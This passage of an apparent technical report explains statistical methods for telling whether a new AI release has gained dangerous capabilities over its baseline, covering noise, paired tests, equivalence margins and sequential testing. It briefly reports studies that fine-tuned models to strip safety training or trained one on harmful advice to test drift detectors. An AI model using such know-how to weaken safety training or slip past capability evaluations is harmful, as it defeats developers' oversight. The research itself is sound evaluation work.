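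| True difference | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median spread, detecting a one-point change takes 36 runs of each agent, or 36,000 attempts in total on a 500-task test. Checking only for gains, as in the ten-release example, takes somewhat fewer runs, with 28 for a one-point gain and 7 for a two-point gain. On a test as small as AgentLens, where the pass rate has a spread of 6.3 points, detecting a 5-point change would take about 25 runs of each agent.

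These numbers apply only if the developer already knows the spread. One or two runs are too few to estimate it, so even the entries with the fewest runs in the table depend on earlier repeated runs of a similar model on the same test. The numbers also account only for the noise from repeated attempts. Thirty-six runs can show that a new release does better on these 500 tasks, but it might not do better on others.

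A developer could nearly halve the cost by reusing old baseline runs, with a few new ones to check that the test conditions have not changed.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

When a model improves, its scores can become more or less noisy. Noise increases when the model starts to sometimes solve tasks it always failed before, and decreases when it starts to always solve tasks it previously solved only sometimes. The overall effect depends on how many tasks are in each group.

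Mustahsan and colleagues measure consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of reliability long used in psychology and medicine. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, σ<sub>task</sub>²/(σ<sub>task</sub>² + σ<sub>run</sub>²). An ICC of 1 means repeated attempts at a task always have the same result. Mustahsan and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on FRAMES and on the three levels of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a single run's score in percentage points, calculated from the paper's variances.

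| Test | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o spread | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3.8 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3.2 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 2.7 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 2.7 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 4.1 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 6.0 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 3.5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 4.2 |

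On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5's intraclass correlation (ICC) is twice GPT-4o's, yet its score varies more from run to run. GPT-4o failed most of these questions every time, so its results varied little between questions or between runs. The ICC is therefore a poor guide to how much a score will vary between runs, and developers are better off measuring that variation directly.

Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. That requirement is too strict for dangerous capabilities, since a model can become better on average but less predictable. Someone who misuses a model can also try again after a failure, so an inconsistent model may still give them what they need, even if it is unattractive as a product. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5%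 in all five.

The GAIA results also suggest that longer tasks are noisier. Level 1 questions take at most five steps, Level 2 take five to ten, and Level 3 can take any number. GPT-5 scored fairly close to 50% on all three levels, so the total variance was similar. But the share that came from differences between repeated attempts rose from 23% on Level 1 to 26% on Level 2 and 37% on Level 3. However, Level 3 has only 26 questions, and the AI model that graded the answers may have added noise.

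*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested models on 106 office tasks in real business software, most of which took more than 100 steps. For four 2026 models, the best of three attempts earned on average about 8 points more partial credit than a single attempt, so newer models' scores on long tasks still vary substantially between attempts. The paper did not compare long and short tasks of equal difficulty, so its results don't show how much of this variation is due to length.

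Scores on a long task can also look stable because no model finishes it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 tied for the most tasks completed on SaaS-Bench, with only four out of 106 (3.8%), although Opus 4.7 earned 7 points more partial credit. A developer that counts only completed tasks would see little noise on such a test but could miss real progress.

When a model succeeds only some of the time, a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. The later Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An update that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts might therefore be no better.

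## Comparing two releases on the same tasks

A developer can run a new release on the same tasks as the baseline and compare the results task by task. This paired comparison removes much of the noise from the choice of tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises both scores. It needs no extra runs, but the developer has to keep both models' results on every task, not just the two totals.

### Why pairing reduces the noise

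Suppose the baseline and a new release each make one attempt at the same 500 tasks, with these results:

| | New release solves | New release fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline solves | 210 | 40 | 250 |
| Baseline fails | 55 | 195 | 250 |
| Total | 265 | 235 | 500 |

The score has risen from 50% to 53%. Let *a* be the baseline's result on a task (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *b* the new release's result. Over *n* tasks, the variance of the mean difference is

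Var(mean of *b* − *a*) = (Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*))/*n*

The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive when the two models tend to solve the same tasks. If each model were tested on a different random set of tasks, the covariance would be zero. Here both variances are about 0.25, and the covariance is 210/500 − 0.50 × 0.53, or 0.155. Subtracting it twice lowers the top of the fraction from 0.499 to 0.189, so the standard error of the gain falls from 3.2 points to 1.9. Without pairing, each model would need about 1,320 tasks for the same precision.

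The two models' scores covary because some tasks are harder than others. Luck on a single attempt is independent for the two models, so pairing cannot remove it.

These methods are old, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued that research on AI evaluations had largely ignored them. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended analysing differences question by question and calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs:

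*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>)/δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² measures how much the models' true difference varies from question to question. The σ² terms are the two models' run-to-run variances, and the *K* terms are their numbers of attempts per question. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The example uses 1/9 for ω², but its own assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to about 730.

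Wang later compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single model's score. For 500 tasks and a score of 50%, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.2 points, close to the 1.9 in the example.

Wang also showed how much repeated attempts help in detecting small differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another example, two models trained from the same starting point attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive stages of training raised it to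 3.5. Minor releases are often related this closely to their baselines.

### McNemar's test

A task that both models solve, or both fail, gives no information about which model is better. McNemar's test, published in 1947, therefore uses only the discordant tasks, which one model solves and the other does not. If the two models are equally capable, a discordant task is as likely to favour one as the other. With 55 newly solved and 40 newly failed tasks, the test gives

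*z* = (55 − 40)/√(55 + 40) = 1.54

The gain is not statistically significant, because a one-sided test for gains with a 5% false-alarm rate requires a *z* of at least 1.645. Ignoring the pairing would lower *z* to 0.95. If the true gain were 3 points, the paired test would detect it about 46% of the time and the unpaired test about 24%.

The formula for *z* relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. Suppose a 60-task test has eight newly solved and two newly failed tasks. If nothing has changed, the approximate probability of a result at least this favourable is 2.9%. The exact probability is 5.5%, the same as that of at least eight heads in ten fair coin tosses, so the gain just misses significance at the 5% level.

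Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this exact version to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. To look for capability gains, a developer would count in the opposite direction. Using a less precise format for part of the computation lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 0.79 points on about 25,000 questions. If accuracy had not changed, a drop that large would occur about 0.002% of the time. The pooled test also detected a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions.

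The number of discordant tasks, those on which the two releases get different results, is not by itself evidence of a gain or loss. Kübler and colleagues found that repeating a run changed the result on 1.3% of questions, and changing the hardware or software did so on up to 2.8%, without any significant loss of accuracy. Two altered versions of Llama-3.1 8B each gave different results from the original on about 9% of questions, but only one was measurably worse.

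Agents change their results far more often. The run-to-run spread of DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which implies that two runs of the unchanged agent would differ on about 22% of tasks. The two releases in the worked example differ on 19%, which repeated runs of one model could produce. The comparison should therefore test whether newly solved tasks outnumber newly failed ones by more than chance allows.

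Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results rarely change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining 6,428 included more than 85% of the questions on which two compressed versions differed from the original. A developer looking for new dangerous capabilities should still keep tasks that the baseline always fails, because a new ability would appear there.

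When a developer has several tests, it can add up the discordant tasks from all of them, which works best if the change is spread widely. It can instead look at the test with the strongest result and correct for having picked it, which works best if only one test has changed. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from each test, is a compromise. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three methods does. This can make the false-alarm rate up to three times that of each method, so a developer can keep the overall rate to 5% by setting each at about 1.7%.

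### Ruling out a gain larger than a margin

The 3-point gain was not significant, but its one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.2 points (3 + 1.645 × 1.94). If the developer had decided beforehand that a 5-point gain would matter, it could not rule one out.

Unlike a significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least a margin the developer sets. The developer can call them equivalent only if the data reject this assumption in both directions. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting a difference from certifying equivalence.

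For dangerous capabilities, the developer needs to check only for an increase. It can adapt the non-inferiority test from drug trials, which rules out a loss larger than a chosen margin, to rule out a gain larger than the margin instead. As in those trials, a small or noisy test will usually fail to rule it out.

The table shows how many tasks a developer needs for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain, if each model attempts each task once and the two models' results differ on 19% of tasks.

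| True gain | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 470 |
| 1 point | 730 |
| 2 points | 1,300 |
| 3 points | 2,920 |
| 4 points | 11,600 |

A 500-task test is large enough to rule out a gain of 5 points or more if the release has not improved at all. If the release has improved by 3 points, the test has only about a 27% chance of ruling out a gain that large. More attempts per task would help, but a developer should still expect some harmless releases to fail the test and need further testing.

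A difference between two scores can be statistically significant and still small enough for the scores to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. Four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 points, which is within the equivalence margin of 10 points.

The conclusion depends on the margin, so the developer has to justify the choice of margin. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used a margin of 0.3 on a seven-point quality scale. Kaplan set it before the main run, below any difference the AI judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot tests. With 220 prompts, the confidence interval extended about 0.11 points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.05 would have taken about 1,100 prompts.

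*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 points because the best group of models was 30 to 48 points ahead of the next, and repeated the analysis with margins of 3 and 7. That reasoning suits someone choosing between products. For a dangerous capability, the margin should depend on the distance between the baseline score and the threshold. If the baseline scores 50% and the threshold is 60%, a 10-point margin would allow a release to reach the threshold, while a 2-point margin would require a far larger test.

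The choice of margin can easily decide whether two systems count as equivalent. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared several systems on 635 rules, with a margin of 5 points set in advance. A system built on GPT-5.3-chat counted as equivalent to GPT-5.2 but not to Claude Opus 4.6, which would have required a margin of 7 points. Each system ran only once, so the intervals leave out run-to-run noise, and the margins needed may be larger.

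A developer could also report the smallest margin its data supports, which is 6.2 points in the worked example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound and does not treat it as proof of equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that a smaller difference would be harmless. It also warns that such bounds do not limit small changes that build up over repeated generations, so the margin should apply to the gain over the fixed baseline.

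### Running both releases under the same conditions

Pairing works only if both models are given the same task. Jarmak describes an experiment in which one system received a modified copy of a software project and the other received the original, so the comparison was no longer paired even though the tasks had the same names. Both releases need the same files, tools, permissions, time limits and scoring software, and the developer should record the version of each.

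The two models should also run at the same time on the same infrastructure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. That is as large as the whole gain in the worked example. Kaplan therefore served the modified and original versions side by side for most comparisons. A developer can also interleave the two releases' runs in random order, so that a slow hour or a failing web service affects both about equally.

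Developers can check the whole procedure by running the baseline twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so repeated checks should find a significant difference only about as often as the chosen false-alarm rate. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance. If a developer finds many more significant differences than expected, something other than the model is changing the scores.

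Each model should attempt each task several times. The developer then compares success rates rather than single results, so it needs the mean and standard error of the differences instead of McNemar's test. Jarmak recommends at least three repeats, but three is too few to measure run-to-run variance well. Another reason not to lower the temperature to reduce noise, according to Miller, is that doing so can increase the variation between questions.

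Both releases also have to run at the same reasoning effort, and if users can choose the effort, the comparison needs to cover more than one level. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning on, the two gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest almost equally often. With reasoning off, the version trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. This was a change in behaviour rather than ability, but a change in capability could also appear at one setting and not another.

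Ten tasks about the same piece of software provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, so the standard error needs to account for such groups, which statisticians call clusters. Miller calculated standard errors with and without this adjustment on three tests. Allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 texts, and almost doubled it on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages.

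Suppose the 500 tasks in the worked example came in 50 groups of ten, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.1. The standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 points, and the upper bound on the gain from 6.2 to 7.4. A developer can allow for this correlation by resampling whole groups instead of single tasks when estimating the uncertainty. Kaplan did this for questions that each came in six wordings.

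Finally, the developer has to keep the old model and match its results to the new model's by task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) retained the results on 5,000 tasks under each condition but did not record which results belonged to the same task. That ruled out a paired test, so the paper based its claim of equivalence on three run averages. The developer needs the old model as well as its stored results because it has to rerun the baseline whenever it repairs a task or changes the scaffold.

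### Large changes behind a small net gain

The worked example had a net gain of 15 tasks, but the results changed on 95 tasks. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined such changes between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a minor update, and between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, a new generation. The test had 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics, and each model answered every question ten times.

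Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, the index is

RCI = (*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>)/*S*<sub>diff</sub>

Here *p* is the share of the ten attempts that were correct. *S*<sub>diff</sub> is the typical difference expected from measurement error, estimated from how well random halves of the ten attempts agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. Cacioli left out questions that both models always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly.

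| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions left out | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Questions analysed | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 | 306 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 | 254 |
| Net improvement | 51 | 52 |
| Median change among changed questions | 50 points | 90 points |

Hundreds of changes in both directions largely cancelled out, leaving overall gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points. These overall figures also don't show losses in whole subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law.

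Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. *S*<sub>diff</sub> was 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. But if a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from that same model will differ by at least that much about half the time. *S*<sub>diff</sub> is too small for such questions because the same value is used for every question, and it also reflects the many on which the models hardly vary. The largest changes are much harder to explain by chance. On half of the questions where Qwen's score changed, it moved by 90 percentage points or more, for example from no correct answers to nine.

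Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by randomly swapping the labels of the old and new versions. For Qwen, chance alone would produce at most 299 changes in one direction 95% of the time. The 306 improvements narrowly exceeded this limit, but the 254 deteriorations did not. Because swapping the labels reverses a change without altering its size, this check can show whether one direction dominates but not whether the individual changes are real.

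For Llama, the table's counts of improvements and deteriorations both exceed the reported limit of 229, but the paper's figures conflict. Those counts add up to 591 changed questions, while the percentages given for the full benchmark imply only 426, about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations. The limit of 229 is consistent with the smaller total. Neither count would then exceed the limit, and the net improvement would be about 14 questions, not 51.

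A single attempt at temperature 0 was a poor way to identify the questions on which performance had changed. For Llama, it missed 42% of the changes that the index classified as reliable, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable according to the index.

The study covers only two pairs of small, compressed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently. More than half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show any change. Not every update causes such changes. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether they could solve a problem, then checked which problems they could still solve. Across eight settings in mathematics and coding, 4.5% of the problems changed status, less than the 5.4% or so expected from sampling noise alone.

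A developer should compare the number of tasks whose results change between the two releases with the number whose results change between two runs of the baseline. It should also report results by category, because a release could become better at planning network attacks and worse at writing the code for them, and still have the same total score.

### Testing individual tasks

A developer who runs each task several times can also test each one separately to find where the gain occurred, but testing many tasks can produce many false findings. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, testing 500 unchanged tasks would produce up to 25 false findings on average. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same calculation for 60 tests, which would produce about three.

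The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 500 tasks, each result would need a *p*-value of 0.0001 or less. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had changed between releases. With ten attempts per model, a task that the baseline never solved would meet this threshold only if the new release solved it at least nine times. The correction limits the chance of any false finding, but it would miss most real improvements.

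The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The developer sorts the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *j* at which the *p*-value is no larger than 0.05 × *j*/*M*. The developer then accepts that result and all those with smaller *p*-values. For example, a task that rises from one success in ten attempts to eight has a one-sided *p*-value of 0.0027. Among 500 tasks, the developer would accept this result if at least 28 tasks, including this one, had *p*-values that small.

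The developer has to decide in advance which tests to group together. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) put its 252 main comparisons in one group and declared separate groups for its other questions. A developer could likewise group cybersecurity and biology tests separately, so that many unchanged tasks in one field do not make it harder to detect a gain in the other.

A 5% false discovery rate still allows some false findings, so the developer should rerun the flagged tasks on both models. Even if no single task shows a significant change, the overall gain may still be real. With ten attempts per task, the individual tests would rarely detect a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% on every task, but the paired comparison of all 500 tasks would detect it easily.

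## Sequential tests: stopping when the evidence is enough

Agent evaluations are expensive, so a developer comparing a new release with its baseline will want to check the results as each task finishes and stop once they seem clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test raises the false-alarm rate. Sequential tests control the error rates even when the developer checks early.

### Looking early at an ordinary test

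The usual *p*-value assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. If the developer checks it repeatedly as results come in and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, each check is another opportunity for a low value to occur by chance. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2023) simulated thousands of comparisons between two equally good versions of a product. A single test at the end gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. Stopping at the first significant result raised this to 8–9% with two looks at the data, 12–13% with four and 24–27% with 20. A developer that checked a 500-task comparison after every 25 tasks would look 20 times.

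Stopping early because nothing seems to have changed causes the opposite error, missing a real change. When the simulated researchers abandoned comparisons that looked unpromising, checking the results 20 times cut the chance of detecting a real difference from 80% to about 30%. This is the worse error for dangerous capabilities, because a missed gain is released with the model, while a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary full evaluation.

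### Wald's test on discordant tasks

Abraham Wald described the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. It compares two hypotheses after every result. To compare two releases, a developer can apply it to the discordant tasks, counting each as a win if the new release solved it and a loss if the baseline did.

1. The developer chooses two hypotheses. Here, the new release wins 50% of discordant tasks if nothing has changed and 60% if it has improved by an amount that matters.
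2. It chooses the error rates, here 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses.
3. It calculates an upper limit, ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and a lower limit, ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.
4. Starting from zero, it adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 for each win and subtracts 0.223 for each loss, because ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.223.
5. It stops with an alarm when the total reaches the upper limit, stops without one when the total reaches the lower limit, and otherwise continues.

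The total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. At the upper limit, the results are 18 times as probable under a 60% share as under an even split. The fastest possible alarm takes 16 wins in a row, and the fastest stop without an alarm takes 11 losses in a row.

The expected length of the test is the average final total divided by the average step. If the true share is 60%, the total ends near 2.89 nine times out of ten and near −2.25 the other time, for an average of 2.38. The average step is 0.0201, so the test takes about 118 discordant tasks on average. If nothing has changed, it takes about 98. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 210. The true averages for Wald's test are slightly higher, because the total usually overshoots the limit a little.

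In the earlier 500-task comparison, the two releases had different results on 19% of tasks. At that rate, Wald's test would need about 620 tasks on average if the change is real and 515 if it is not, compared with about 1,100 for the fixed-size test. A 60% share of the discordant tasks would mean a gain of 3.8 points. If the releases differed on 30% of tasks, the same share would mean a gain of 6 points, so the developer has to choose the share based on both its margin and the expected number of discordant tasks.

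That comparison had 55 wins and 40 losses, which gives a total of 1.10. This is between the two limits, so the test would continue. With only 95 discordant tasks, Wald's test will still be undecided about half the time, whether or not the gain is real.

The test takes longest when the true share lies between the two hypothesized values. At a true share of 55%, a gain of 1.9 points, it needs about 160 discordant tasks on average, and more than a quarter of runs need over 210. At that share, it raises an alarm about 44% of the time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because it might never end in such cases. With enough independent tasks it always ends, but a developer with a limited supply needs a maximum length and a rule for undecided results.

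### Planned looks

A group-sequential design sets the number of looks at the data in advance and requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. This suits agent evaluations that run in batches. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives the *p*-value limits for five evenly spaced looks. Pocock's rule requires a *p*-value below about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts with a very strict limit and ends at about 0.04. Both keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A later version, alpha-spending, lets researchers change the timing of the looks, which helps if a batch takes longer than planned.

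A sequential test needs a larger maximum sample than a fixed-size test with the same power. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the O'Brien–Fleming rule required 0.4% more users with two looks and 4.8% more with 20. When the test could also stop because a difference had become unlikely, the increases were 3.8% and 9.2%. Pocock's rule with five looks needs a maximum sample about 23% larger at 80% power, but it detects large changes sooner.

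### Bets and running intervals

Wald's test and group-sequential designs require the developer to choose a stopping rule in advance. Newer methods let the developer stop at any time, for any reason. One uses e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as what a gambler wins in a fair game by betting against the hypothesis of no change.

For two releases, the gambler could start with one dollar and stake 20% of the current sum on the new release at every discordant task. A win multiplies the sum by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the releases are equally capable, these factors average 1, so the gambler has no expected profit. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The developer raises an alarm if the sum reaches 20 dollars. The logarithm of the sum is the same running total as in Wald's test, with an alarm limit of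 3.00 and no lower limit.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that the false-alarm guarantee holds even if someone stops or extends the test for unplanned reasons. There is no matching guarantee against missing a real change. At a true share of 60%, the gambler needs about 149 discordant tasks on average to reach 20 dollars. If only 210 are available, the chance of an alarm is just under 80%, compared with 90% for the fixed-size test. If nothing has changed, the test usually runs until the developer gives up, but ending without an alarm is not evidence that the release is safe.

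*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test for updated models. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts how to bet on the next ones, and a tolerance setting lets the test ignore small changes. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training, then tested for changes in the toxicity of their answers. The test detected almost 80% of the least changed versions within 2,000 prompts, and needed only hundreds of prompts for larger changes. When the researchers compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Toxicity scores are easy to collect, but few dangerous-capability tests have 2,000 tasks.

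*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a method intended to reduce the loss of power. After each result, the method calculates the probability that an ordinary test would find a significant difference at its planned sample size if the remaining results came from unchanged models. It stops and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough.

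A developer that wants to know the size of the gain can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated after every task. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned sample size, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it in every interval. The developer can therefore stop testing as soon as the upper end of an interval falls below its chosen margin, and rule out a gain larger than that margin.

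Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple 95% version for the average of *t* independent results that each lie between −1 and 1, as paired differences do:

average ± 1.7 × √((ln ln(2*t*) + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05))/*t*)

After 500 tasks this gives ±18 points, which is too wide to be useful for a minor release, because the formula allows for the largest possible variance while most paired differences are zero. Howard and colleagues also derive versions that adapt to the measured variance, and they found that a good confidence sequence can stay less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval. The ordinary interval in the 500-task comparison is ±3.8 points. Doubling it would give ±7.6, and narrowing that back to ±3.8 would take roughly four times as many tasks.

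### How much evaluation the tests save

The savings depend mainly on how different the models are. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of leading models that work with images and text. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the full benchmark of about 14,400 questions. The sequential test could separate 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions could separate only 55%.

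Letting the test stop when two models were within 2 points of each other saved more questions, because nearly equal pairs no longer needed the full benchmark. In the trial most like a developer's decision about a new release, the test stopped once a gain of at least 2 points was either established or unlikely, and it used 63% of the questions on average.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's test to agents to detect losses of ability, and reported 78% fewer trials across three kinds of business task. For a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, the paper gives an average of 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse, compared with 109 in a fixed-size test. But its own formulas give about 54 trials in both cases, and a fixed-size test of the same two hypotheses needs about 101, so the saving in this example is nearer to half. The saving can be larger when an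 agent is far better or worse than both hypotheses assume. For example, an agent that never failed would pass after 20 trials.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from AISI that stops an evaluation when the score is precise enough, by default when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. The tool can stop sooner if the interval stops narrowing. Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, most with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, and calculated where the tool would have stopped. It would have cut 57% to 97% of the attempts (59% to 84% on pass/fail tests) and moved the scores by an average of 0.6 points. When a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, the tool treats the interval as five times wider, so it does not stop before a rare success has had a chance to appear.

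An interval 5 points wide is still too coarse to reveal a gain of one or two points. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80%. Pilditch argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid under any stopping rule, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that for Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, this holds only under specific conditions. A developer that needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate should therefore not rely on this tool for one.

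In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed published results to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong conclusions in each direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons, and required a representative mix of tasks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
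| AppWorld | Using apps through code | 15% |
| tau-bench | Customer service with tools | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repairing software | More than 95% |

With a quarter of the tasks, the method made few errors on SWE-bench Verified but left 94% of comparisons undecided, partly because of its strict rule on the mix of tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, requiring a lead of 10 points instead of any lead reduced the share of tasks needed to 35%.

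*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, also warns that telling apart models of similar ability may take almost the whole benchmark. For a minor release, a developer should therefore plan to run the full set of tasks and not count on stopping early, which is most likely when the new release is much better than the last.

### A new test at every release

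These methods limit false alarms from repeated looks at one release, but each new release starts a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. At one release every 16 days, a developer would run about 23 tests a year. If capability never changed and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

The developer can instead set an error budget for the year and divide it among the releases. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes two ways to do so. An even split requires a known maximum number of tests, while a decreasing split works for any number because the shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the budget. For example, the share of test *i* can be proportional to *i*<sup>−1.6</sup>.

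The table applies both to a 20% yearly budget and shows the power to detect a 5-point gain over the baseline in the ten-release example. That power was 76% when each release had its own 5% false-alarm rate.

| Release | Even split: false-alarm rate | Even split: power | Decreasing split: false-alarm rate | Decreasing split: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.87% | 49% | 8.7% | 84% |
| 10th | 0.87% | 49% | 0.22% | 31% |
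| 23rd | 0.87% | 49% | 0.06% | 19% |

The decreasing split is a poor fit for capability testing because it gives the weakest tests to later releases, which have had the most time to build up gains over the baseline. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls it "alpha-death" when so little of the budget remains that almost nothing can raise an alarm. An even split avoids this, and the developer can start a new budget after each full evaluation.

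Comparisons with the same baseline are not independent, since an unlucky baseline run affects them all. According to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024), dividing the false-alarm budget works whatever the dependence, but it is generally conservative, so it produces fewer false alarms than allowed and misses more real changes. A developer could reasonably choose a less strict limit of 5% per release. It would then expect about 1.15 unnecessary full evaluations a year, which may be acceptable in order to keep 76% power.

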